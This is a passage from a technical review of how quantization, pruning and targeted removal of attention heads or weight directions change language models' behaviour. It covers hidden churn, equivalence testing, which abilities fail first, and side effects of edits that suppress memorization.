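The last row divides one median by the other. The median of the ratios for individual comparisons, excluding those with no net change, is 3.85. Newer models changed much less, but their scores understated the change by about the same factor as older models' scores did.

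In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy. They still differed on individual items in 128 of these, and median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a compressed 7-billion-weight model on one subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Of the 198 items, 34 (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed while the score stayed the same.

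Singh warns against treating this case as typical, because equal counts are more likely to occur by chance in a small test and the model belongs to the older, noisier group. The survey includes only models that someone chose to compress, test and publish, so it can't show how quantization behaves in general, and it contains no targeted removals.

A controlled experiment in the same work compared two ways of compressing a model to 4 bits. On 1,000 math problems, the two versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart, but switching from one to the other changed 9.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. This was the most extreme of eight combinations of model and test, but across all eight, the number of answers that changed in either direction was still a median of 12.7 times the net change. In five of the eight, the better method depended on which random sample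 of text the compression software used for calibration. An engineer choosing between two sets of heads to delete might face the same problem if their scores are nearly equal.

### Which answers flip

As many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is surprising because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one, so random changes ought to do more harm than good. Dutta and colleagues explained the balance by the model's lead, the difference in probability between its top two options. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average lead of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

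Suppose a model starts with 600 right and 400 wrong answers. At those rates, 30 right answers would become wrong and about 53 wrong ones would change. If half of those 53 changed to the right option, about 26 would become right, and accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. By chance, a third would change to the right option, but Dutta and colleagues found that the share is usually higher because the remaining options are not equally likely.

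In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined the role of close calls across 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio recorded the positions where the most likely next token changed. These changes were not scored as right or wrong answers.

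A simple inequality limits when a flip can happen. Let δ be the lead of the most likely token over the second, and let TV, the total variation, be the amount of probability that the alteration moves from some tokens to others. The top token can change only if

TV ≥ δ / 2

If a model's most likely token has a probability of 52% and the runner-up has 46%, moving 3 percentage points from the first to the second makes them equal. If the probabilities are 95% and 3%, it takes 46 points. Compression usually moves little probability, so most changes in the top token happen where the top two were already close. At such positions, the alterations narrowed the lead about as often as they widened it, and most affected it much as random noise would.

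A targeted removal may not behave like noise. The company picked its heads because they raise the probability of insults, so deleting them should lower the probability of those tokens nearly every time. When a moderator asks for an exact quotation of an abusive message, this could change even a confident prediction. The resulting errors would all be in the same direction, and an equal number of wrong answers wouldn't necessarily become correct. Felicio also cautions that the results may not apply to changes that don't resemble noise, and found that removing layers already deviates somewhat from the pattern.

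Accuracy also misses changes that don't affect whether an answer is right. A right answer whose lead shrinks from 90 points to 5 still counts as right, though a slight rewording of the question might now change it. Accuracy also can't fall once a model gets everything wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore judged the effects of single heads by the log-probability of the right answer, which kept falling where accuracy had reached its floor.

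### How much churn is damage?

Some churn occurs even if nobody changes the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out that computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The same model can then produce different text on different hardware, or when it processes a request alongside different requests, even with random sampling off. They criticize Dutta and colleagues for overlooking this and for giving no measure of statistical uncertainty. An engineer can address the first problem by running the original model twice and measuring the churn between the two runs.

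Scores also depend on how the test is run and scored. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and reported accuracy on math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% even though the model's output was identical. In a small study of one unmodified model, five changes to the test setup each caused between 0.84 and 1.59 times as much churn as quantization did on average. A comparison before and after a removal therefore means little unless the prompts, software and scoring rules are the same.

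Even churn caused by an edit can be harmless. Felicio compared two ways of pruning a model with 4 billion weights. Both changed nearly the same share of its predictions, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. But Dutta and colleagues found that models with high churn did clearly worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4, than expected from their multiple-choice scores. High churn is therefore a reason to inspect a model more closely, but it doesn't show whether the edit made the model worse.

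Churn doesn't show that rare behaviors degrade more than common ones. A churn of 10% could consist of near-guesses on trivia questions, half of which healed, or it could include every request to quote an abusive message. Telling these cases apart requires counting broken and healed items separately for each behavior, as studies of compression have done for some capabilities. Churn is also an average over test items, so losing a behavior that appears once in 10,000 prompts would add less than 0.01 points to it.

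### Why finding no difference doesn't show equivalence

Researchers usually use a significance test to decide whether a score has really dropped. Kübler and colleagues adapted one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It counts only the items that the model got right before the edit and wrong after, or the reverse. If the edit left true accuracy unchanged, each of these items was equally likely to change in either direction. If more items went from right to wrong than chance would explain, that is evidence of a decline. With enough items, the method can detect a drop as small as 0.3 points.

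A test with few prompts detects very little. Suppose the company tests 200 prompts, and 14 answers go from right to wrong while 10 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, 14 or more of the 24 would be losses 27% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model is unchanged, because the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2. The true loss could be three times the observed one.

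Singh tested every comparison in the survey for a significant difference and for equivalence to within 2 points. The data could establish neither in 69% of the comparisons of older models and 78% of those of newer ones.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing important changed. The engineer first sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then has to show that the true change is smaller. The standard method uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, one test has to rule out a loss of at least 2 points, and the other a gain of that size. Both succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

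The number of items this takes depends on churn. Give each item a value of −1 if it breaks, +1 if it heals and 0 if it does neither. The average of these values is the net change. When breaks and heals are equally common, the average is zero and the variance equals the churn, because every item that changed contributes 1 and every other item contributes 0. Singh accordingly uses the planning formula

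n = ((z₁ + z₂) · √churn / margin)²

where z₁ = 1.6449 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and z₂ = 0.8416 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero. Median churn on MMLU is 0.14, so for a margin of 2 points

n = ((1.6449 + 0.8416) · √0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,164 items

This figure is somewhat too low. Setting z₂ to 0.8416 leaves a 20% chance of failing each of the two tests, so the model has only about a 60% chance of passing both. For an 80% chance, z₂ has to be 1.2816, which raises the requirement to about 3,000 items, or more if the true change isn't zero.

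Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. By Singh's formula, MMLU needs 2,164 items for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1 point. A test's difficulty affects this number only by changing churn. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has a median churn of 0.048 and needs 749 items for a margin of 2 points. Treating the two models' scores as independent samples, as if they had answered different questions, would raise the MMLU figure for a 2-point margin from 2,164 to 7,727.

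Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin declared in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks it was based on. Five came with too little information to apply the formula above. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough items for a margin of 2 points, and one was borderline. The claims may well be true, but nobody outside the teams that made them could check which answers had changed.

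Passing an equivalence test is weak evidence that a model has kept its rare behaviors. With a margin of 2 points, a model could pass after losing any behavior that makes up less than 2% of the test. Ruling out the 0.0095-point loss from the start of this section would require a margin that small and, at MMLU's churn, about 130 million test items. If someone knows which behavior to test, ten prompts that call for it would be enough to reveal a fall from 95% to zero.

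## What does compression remove first?

Compression research offers some guidance on which behaviors to test, because several teams have damaged models by increasing amounts and recorded which abilities failed first. This evidence is again indirect for the company with the toxic heads.

### Images on which pruned networks disagree

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for losses in image classifiers whose average accuracy had barely changed after pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of four levels of pruning, setting the smallest weights to zero during training. For each test image, they compared the label most unpruned networks chose with the label most pruned networks chose, and called the image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if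 the two differed. They also tested whether the accuracy of each class changed by more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Weights pruned | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | PIEs among 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 points, but the drop was very uneven across classes. Among the classes with a significant change, the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

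The counts at light pruning mean less, partly because chance alone would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes at the 5% significance threshold Hooker and colleagues used. Storing the weights with 16 bits hardly affects a network's output, yet it led to 58 flagged classes and 2,019 PIEs, more PIEs than pruning 30% of the weights produced. Many PIEs therefore probably reflect differences between training runs.

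To find out how PIEs differ from other images, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images, half of them PIEs. Classifying the image required telling apart similar categories, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, for 43.6% of PIEs and 8.9% of other images. Several objects appeared in 59.2% of PIEs and 39.5% of the rest. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of PIEs and 8.9% of the rest. Blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures were about equally common in both groups.

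Even the unpruned network got only 39.8% of a sample of PIEs right, so pruning could not have caused the errors on many of them. Some PIEs are also ambiguous but not rare, such as a photograph of a canoe with a paddle, although Hooker and colleagues describe PIEs as part of the long tail of unusual examples.

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested rarity more directly by counting the training images for each class. In their set of chest X-rays, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods they tried, it generally took less pruning to cut a class's score by a fifth when the class had fewer images. They suggest that a network builds more redundant representations of diseases that appear often in its training data. Their networks were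 also image classifiers, with an architecture quite different from a transformer's.

### The same test on text

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the comparison with language models, using BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time in both directions. The four tasks were judging whether a movie review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting each of two collections of documents by topic. They tried eight pruning methods, removed between 20% and 99% of the weights, and trained 30 copies for every setting, for a total of 9,840 training runs.

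On the sentence task, pruning 20% of BERT's weights turned 3% to 8% of the test items into PIEs, depending on the method, and pruning half turned 5% to 26% into PIEs. In one example, the text describes a woman painting a mural, and the model must judge the statement that a woman is painting. Unpruned BERT correctly answered that the statement follows from the text, but pruned BERT answered that it contradicts the text.

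Accuracy fell much further on PIEs than on the whole test set. This is partly true by definition. The majority answer changed only on PIEs, so any change in its accuracy has to come from them.

In the two topic-sorting tasks, the number of PIEs in each class was roughly proportional to the size of the class, except in the most frequent classes, so pruning did not disproportionately affect rare topics. PIEs also looked much like other texts. On the sentence task, they were at most 2% longer on average and had at most 6% more difficult words, too small a difference for an auditor to identify them by reading.

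PIEs did cluster among the examples that Tropeano and colleagues call influential. For BERT, they made up as many as 80% to 100% of the most influential training examples. But the influence score measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer during training, so it is largely another measure of difficulty. In both images and text, then, pruning mostly changes predictions on items the model already found hard.

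### One order of failure for many kinds of damage

BERT and the BiLSTM classify text rather than write answers. The fullest study of models that write answers is Wang and Bagci's *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026). Its hypothesis comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which patients lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and the ability to name things before the ability to recognize them. If what a network has learned determines the order of loss, the order should be similar wherever the damage occurs.

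Wang and Bagci damaged eight chat models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, ablating neurons and deleting layers. The other three were common compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT prune the weights that contribute least on a sample of calibration text, while GPTQ quantizes the weights in a way designed to compensate for the resulting errors. Wang and Bagci measured 16 tasks, including addition, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and several multiple-choice tests. They posed each task in four formats, for 64 measures in all.

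To compare measures, they first corrected for guessing:

c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy before damage − chance)

Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing scores 50%, the model has lost half of its ability above chance, so c is 0.5. If the model must write a name and guessing scores zero, the same drop gives a c of 0.92. Without this correction, a badly damaged ability can look robust on a multiple-choice test. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which abilities are most fragile, and nine of them shrank, vanished or reversed once the scores were on a common scale.

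They then described the decline with a simple formula:

c = exp(−n · h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every measure, and n is the fragility of one measure. At h = 0.1, the model keeps 95% of a robust ability with n = 0.5 and 67% of a fragile one with n = 4. At h = 0.5, it keeps 78% of the robust ability and 14% of the fragile one. Under this formula, more damage reduces every ability but never changes which ones lose the most. When fitted separately to each combination of model and damage, the formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variation.

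Two kinds of damage produce the same order if their values of n rise and fall together across tasks. Wang and Bagci compared the part of n that depends on the task, leaving out the effect of the format. Within one model, the median correlation was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. A few extreme tasks account for some of this agreement, but the correlation with compression was still 0.727 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one. When they shuffled the task labels, the correlation stayed below 0.184 in 95% of trials.

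The thresholds for these tests were preregistered, meaning they were set in advance. The compression result is the more surprising of the two, because Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights by their contribution to calibration text rather than at random. That could have produced a different order, but the order was mostly the same.

### What makes an ability fragile

Three properties predicted which abilities failed early. One was the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one, which Wang and Bagci measured on the undamaged model. In every model, tasks with smaller margins tended to fail sooner, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73.

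They offer an explanation that extends the earlier point about close calls. Suppose the right answer leads by m, and damage changes that lead by σ · ξ, where σ is the size of the disturbance and ξ is random. The answer stays right as long as

m + σ · ξ > 0

so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. If the exponential formula also holds, the only possible relation between fragility and margin is a power law:

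n ∝ 1 / m^β

Across the eight models, the median β was 1.95. At β = 2, halving the margin makes an ability four times as fragile. Wang and Bagci derived this relationship after seeing the data, so it is less secure than their preregistered results.

The second property is how common the answer is. The test included only questions that the undamaged model had answered correctly. Frequency was how often the answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text, or, for capitals, how many texts mention both the country and its capital. A fact's survival was the share of all damaged versions of the model that still got it right. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ, a set of science questions, and the correlation was positive in all eight models for both tasks. In a control task, where the model only had to look up a code given in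 the prompt, the code's frequency hardly mattered (0.08).

When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named one that appears more often in text than the right one. A user may therefore get a fluent, plausible answer with no sign that the model is damaged.

This is the best available evidence that rare facts disappear first, but the correlation is only about 0.4, so many obscure facts survive and some common ones are lost. The evidence also covers only rare answers, not rare languages or rare situations.

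The third property, answer format, mattered more. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing from a list, writing it in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice, separated by a comma, was 8 times as fragile. Much of this fragility came from failures to follow the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. Four preregistered attempts failed to explain why writing an answer twice is harder than producing JSON.

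For each of the three properties, Wang and Bagci compared the share of ability that survived at the two extremes. The gap was 0.42 between the most and least robust formats, 0.33 between tasks with large and small margins, and 0.17 between common and rare answers. A tester who checks rare facts only with multiple-choice questions would therefore miss the larger effect of format.

### How much the order can predict

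Wang and Bagci used fragilities measured under random damage to forecast the effects of compression. They estimated h from four tasks on the compressed model and predicted the model's accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for a forecast in which every ability declines equally. The error exceeded their target of 10 points, but even two runs of the same random damage differ by about 12.

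Facts that survived random damage also tended to survive compression, with median correlations between 0.58 and 0.71. Survival under random damage was a better predictor than frequency. This prediction required many damaged copies, because the survival of individual items agreed only weakly (0.17 to 0.33) even between two runs of the same damage.

Forecasts of this kind need questions with known answers. Wang and Bagci also tested three warning signals that don't need such questions: how often the model broke the write-it-twice template, how much its perplexity rose on a fixed text, and how far its predicted probabilities moved from the original model's. They fitted each signal on seven models and used it to predict the loss of ability in the eighth. A perfect signal would score 1, and one no better than always guessing the average loss would score 0. Template failures scored 0.38, below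 the preregistered minimum of 0.5. The change in probabilities scored −0.15, and perplexity, a common check in studies of toxic heads, scored −0.88.

The order also did not hold in two cases. The first was GPTQ, where it agreed with random damage within each model but not between models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for the two pruning methods. The second was long answers. Wang and Bagci tested step-by-step mathematics, programming, instruction following and calls to software functions in four models. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order under noise and under Wanda, fewer than the 12 they had required. In three models, mathematics was more fragile under pruning than under noise. Most requests to an assistant call for long answers, so no order of loss has been established for ordinary use.

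### Do obscure facts really go first?

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) reached what appears to be the opposite conclusion in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion weights and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. After compression, the models still answered questions about well-known entities most accurately, but they had lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those questions than on questions about obscure ones. Under one family of pruning methods, the share of original accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on the obscure group than on the test as a whole.

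Wang and Bagci reply that Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the entity in the question, not the answer. For example, a question that asks which country a little-known village is in may have a well-known answer, such as "France". In Wang and Bagci's data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival even with the country's frequency held constant (0.48 to 0.70), but the country's frequency did not consistently predict survival with the capital's held constant (−0.22 to 0.18).

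They also object that Wu and colleagues did not limit the comparison to facts the original model knew. A model may get some questions about obscure entities right by giving a common default answer, and damaged models favor common answers. But Wu and colleagues also report losses among answers that were right before compression, and the pattern was the same. Deleting 5% of the layers eliminated 19% of the correct answers about obscure entities and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones.

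Default answers could still explain this, because a model that guesses "France" and happens to be right is marked correct both before and after compression. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how common the answers in PopQA are, and Wang and Bagci did not test that dataset. Wu and colleagues also found a less consistent pattern on a second set of questions. The practical lesson for auditors is to sort test questions by how rare the answer is, as well as how rare the subject is.

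Both studies found that damaged models showed little sign of the damage. After mild or moderate compression, the models in Wu and colleagues' study typically assigned their new wrong answers a confidence of 0.4 to 0.6.

### Languages with little data

Languages are the clearest examples of rare inputs, and compression can harm some much more than others. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruning half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. In *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025) shrank multilingual models by up to 92% for three languages with little data and found larger losses where the original model had been trained on less text in the language.

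*UniComp* (2026) reports that compression harmed performance in other languages more than in English, but that the languages with the least data did not consistently lose more than other non-English languages.

Moderate pruning can even improve performance. In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) pruned a multilingual version of BERT while fine-tuning it to find names of people, places and organizations in 40 languages. Removing 50% to 70% of the weights outside the embeddings slightly improved results for 26 of the languages, including Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba, which had only 100 training sentences each. Pruning beyond that level made results worse, especially for the languages with the least fine-tuning data.

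In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) offer a reason for such gains. They trained models to translate from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. At 90% pruning and above, quality fell more sharply on randomly chosen sentences than on very common ones. But on text from unfamiliar sources, such as software manuals, models trained on limited data did better with 90% of their weights pruned than with none.

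In the German results, the unpruned model scored 62.0 on the least typical sentences in the training data, and the pruned model scored 24.9. On equally atypical sentences that neither model had seen, they scored 22.4 and 23.1. Pruning had prevented the model from memorizing rare sentences but had not made it worse at translating new ones. A lower score on rare material can therefore reflect a loss of memorized text rather than a loss of skill, and a test built from training examples would not distinguish the two.

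In both studies, the models continued training as weights were removed, so the remaining weights could adapt. When a company deletes attention heads from a model that has finished training, the remaining weights do not adapt.

A team that prunes a finished model can still influence which languages it gets worse at. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the language of the calibration text, which acts as a preservation set, affects which layers the method deletes. Balancing the languages did not reliably help. When the method deleted two layers from a Llama model, a balanced mixture improved results for Hindi and Marathi but made them much worse for Tamil.

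### From compression to a few deleted heads

Wang and Bagci's study may not apply directly to the company with the toxic heads, because none of the seven kinds of damage it tested involved deleting attention heads. All of them were also much larger than most targeted removals. The lightest random zeroing removed 0.46% of the weights, at least 460 times the share that Orgad and colleagues pruned to reduce harmful answers. Wang and Bagci chose the lightest levels of damage so that the average score fell by about 5%, so a removal that leaves the average unchanged is milder than anything they set out to study.

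The formula also assumes that one number, h, describes the damage to every ability. This is plausible for noise spread across the whole network. But the company chose heads for their contribution to insults, so the damage could be near zero for arithmetic and large for anything that involves abusive language. Each behavior would then need its own value of h, and a robust behavior that shares components with the target could fail before a fragile one that doesn't.

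Some evidence suggests that the order in which tasks fail depends on where the network is damaged. As a control, Wang and Bagci deleted consecutive layers near the end of the network instead of random ones. Only three models retained enough measurable tasks, too few for the preregistered test. In two of them, the order of failure correlated with the order under noise at 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 among the random kinds of damage. In the third, the two orders were uncorrelated (−0.04).

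Studies that imitate brain injuries also link different lesions to different kinds of error. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed some or all of the weights in one matrix at a time in five models with about a billion weights each. They scored the output for symptoms that clinicians look for in people who have lost language after a stroke. Damage to MLP layers more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention had relatively more effect on fluency and the form of words. Early layers were more important for grammar and meaning. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a similar link in a model that names pictures.

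Roll and colleagues found modest differences between the effects of MLP damage and attention damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage, and the mixtures of symptoms overlapped heavily. In a model with 7 billion weights, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. That suggests larger models can tolerate a small removal, but the main test used only 20 prompts about basic language skills and could not have detected the loss of a rare behavior.

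Removing a small part of a model can also do a lot of harm to one task. In *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), pruning about 1% of the MLP channels (neurons) lowered scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 17.8 to 64.5 points in three model families. Changes on two other question-answering tests varied with the model and the hardware. SQuAD scores depend on the exact words of the answer, so some of the drop may come from answers in the wrong form. The damage also depends on which attention heads are deleted. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), deleting random heads raised a GPT-2 model's perplexity from 10 to 147, while deleting heads chosen for being redundant did not seriously damage its language modeling.

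The order of failure is therefore more useful to the company for suggesting which behaviors a removal might damage than for predicting which it will. Narrow margins, uncommon answers and exact wording probably make a behavior vulnerable to any disturbance that reaches it, but whether a removal reaches it depends on which components it shares with the target. Quoting an abusive message exactly already looked vulnerable because it overlaps with insults, and it also requires exact wording.

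Such guesses may not hold for refusals. Wang and Bagci did not test safety-critical uses or the recognition of rare events. A refusal is also usually a free-form reply, which is more like the long answers, where the order failed, than a short answer such as the name of a capital.

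## What else was lost when memorization, repetition, hallucination or bias was removed?

Compression spreads damage over a whole network, but several teams have removed specific parts of a model to stop a single unwanted behavior, such as reciting memorized text, repeating the same phrase, hallucinating (stating falsehoods as facts) or treating people differently by race. Some of them removed much more than the company did when it deleted a few dozen toxic heads, and some checked for side effects much more thoroughly than others.

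### Recitation, arithmetic and obscure facts

Language models can recite some passages of their training text word for word, which can violate copyright or expose private information. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) suppressed this recitation in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Their main result is indirect evidence about component removal because they deleted directions within weight matrices rather than heads or neurons, but they also tested an earlier method that deletes individual weights, which gives direct evidence.

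Their own method relies on curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Moving a distance d in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½ · c · d². Reciting a passage depends on finely tuned weights, so the curvature for that passage is high in a few directions, which differ from passage to passage. Suppose that, across 10,000 texts, one direction has a curvature of 1 on every text, and another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorized passage and 0 on the rest. The second direction's average curvature is only 0.01, compared with 1 for the first. A low average can therefore identify directions used for recitation.

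To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded which patterns of activation commonly enter each weight matrix W, and which patterns in its output affect the loss most. They then wrote the matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = Σ C_ij · u_i · v_jᵀ

Each piece detects one input pattern, v_j, and adds one output pattern, u_i, with strength C_ij. Its average curvature is approximately λ_i · μ_j, where λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern and μ_j measures how strong the input pattern is on average. In three late MLP layers, the edit kept the highest-curvature pieces, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

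Averaging over a preservation set can accidentally leave a rare behavior unprotected. Here the method deliberately removes directions that contribute little on average, so any other ability that depends on rarely used directions should also be at risk.

The earlier method, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual MLP weights to delete, much as Li and colleagues learned which connections to cut in GPT-2. BalancedSubnet makes the model predict memorized passages badly while keeping its loss low on other text. Merullo and colleagues set it to delete about 0.15% of the weights. The scores below are percentages.

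| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| The same kind of question with an article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
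| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Perplexity on general text rose by about 20% after the curvature edit and 24% after BalancedSubnet. A tester with only these figures would have had no reason to expect very different side effects from the two methods.

The curvature edit mainly damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts stored in the model's weights. On the tests that Merullo and colleagues compared, the model kept 66% to 74% of its original score in mathematics and 74% to 86% when answering questions from memory. It kept 93% to 99% when the prompt contained the relevant text, and 95% to 106% in logical reasoning.

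The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, until it had to add 20, 80 and 160. It answered 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorized arithmetic facts or calculates with directions that few other tasks use, but their experiment can't show which.

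They also looked at 26 types of fact. Accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points or not at all, while accuracy on a rare type, companies' chief executives, fell by 78% of its original value. This fits Wang and Bagci's finding that rare answers are more fragile under compression. The ranking from common to rare is approximate, because it comes from a different model with different training data and is based on how regularly that model represents each type of fact. That regularity tends to rise with frequency but isn't a direct count.

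Whether the loss of quotations counts as damage depends on the user. Merullo and colleagues treat it as successful suppression, and a publisher worried about copyright might agree, but a student who wanted to quote *Macbeth* would see a regression. Given the first line of the witches' chant, the original model continued with the next line, while the edited one repeated the words "toil and trouble".

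### What the averages left out

Both edits also show that a small average loss can hide a large loss on particular tasks. The curvature edit lowered the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, by only 2.4 points. Two tasks account for about three-fifths of that drop. The score for counting objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, and the score for multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The mean loss across the other 25 tasks was 1 point.

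BalancedSubnet lowered the average by 3.6 points but damaged a different set of abilities. Accuracy fell by only 2 points on multi-step arithmetic, but it fell from 13.6% to 0.4% on sorting words alphabetically, from 77.2% to 58.8% on ordering adjectives naturally, and from 84.0% to 66.4% on judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Two removals with the same target and similar perplexity can therefore have different side effects.

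Some of the damage from BalancedSubnet appeared only in the generated text. When a prompt resembled something memorized, the model often wrote the word "measure" over and over. It sometimes did this with ordinary prompts too. Asked to complete "The opposite of up is", it wrote "down" and then began repeating "measure". Deliberately making memorized text hard to predict may cause this. Yet on most tokens, BalancedSubnet's ranking of likely next tokens was closer to the original model's than the curvature edit's was. The same study scored this similarity at 0.97 out of 1 for BalancedSubnet and 0.91 for the curvature edit.

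The study also offers a way to predict damage before making an edit. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly the activations from each task interacted with high- and low-curvature directions. Simple addition and subtraction relied more on the low-curvature directions than ordinary text did, and performance on them fell after the edit. Science questions relied on these directions less than memorized passages did, and performance on them held up. The comparison covers only a few tasks. The method doesn't require knowing in advance that arithmetic and recitation have something in common, but it needs examples of each behavior, so it can't predict damage to a behavior nobody thought to check.

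### Deleting heads that one benchmark doesn't need

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* chose which attention heads to remove without using any memorized text. Its method gives every head a switch and trains the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, this turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads. The original model could recite 5,540 passages when given their first 32 tokens, and the pruned model could recite 473. Perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

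As a control, the experimenters deleted the same number of heads at random, five times. These models recited even fewer passages, 330 on average, but their perplexity rose to 147. A model that has lost most of its ability to predict text can't recite much either, so a drop in recitation alone is weak evidence of a successful removal. The control shows that choosing the heads carefully prevented most of this general damage.

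The result held in two larger Pythia models. It also held when the experimenters used LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, to choose heads. In that case, GPT-2's LAMBADA accuracy stayed at about 61% after 558 heads were removed, compared with 20% after random deletion.

The evidence on side effects is much thinner. The experimenters scored each pruned model only on the benchmark used to select its heads, with different examples from the same source. Selection on WikiText and on LAMBADA produced different sets of heads, so a head that is redundant for one may matter for the other, but the paper doesn't report how the WikiText-pruned model did on LAMBADA or the reverse. The same missing comparison limits what can be concluded when deleting a few heads raises an arithmetic score. The paper lists factual recall and reasoning over long texts as untested.

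Pruning to reduce memorization may have made GPT-2 worse at copying a name, a number or an abusive message exactly from its prompt. A head that attends to one position can retrieve a particular token, whereas one that spreads its attention mixes many tokens together. On memorized text, pruning reduced the number of times a head put more than 95% of its attention on a single position by 73%. The count also fell by 64% on ordinary text, mostly because fewer heads remained. Exact copying is worth testing directly, because perplexity on encyclopedia articles would be a poor measure of it.

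### Repetition and learning from examples

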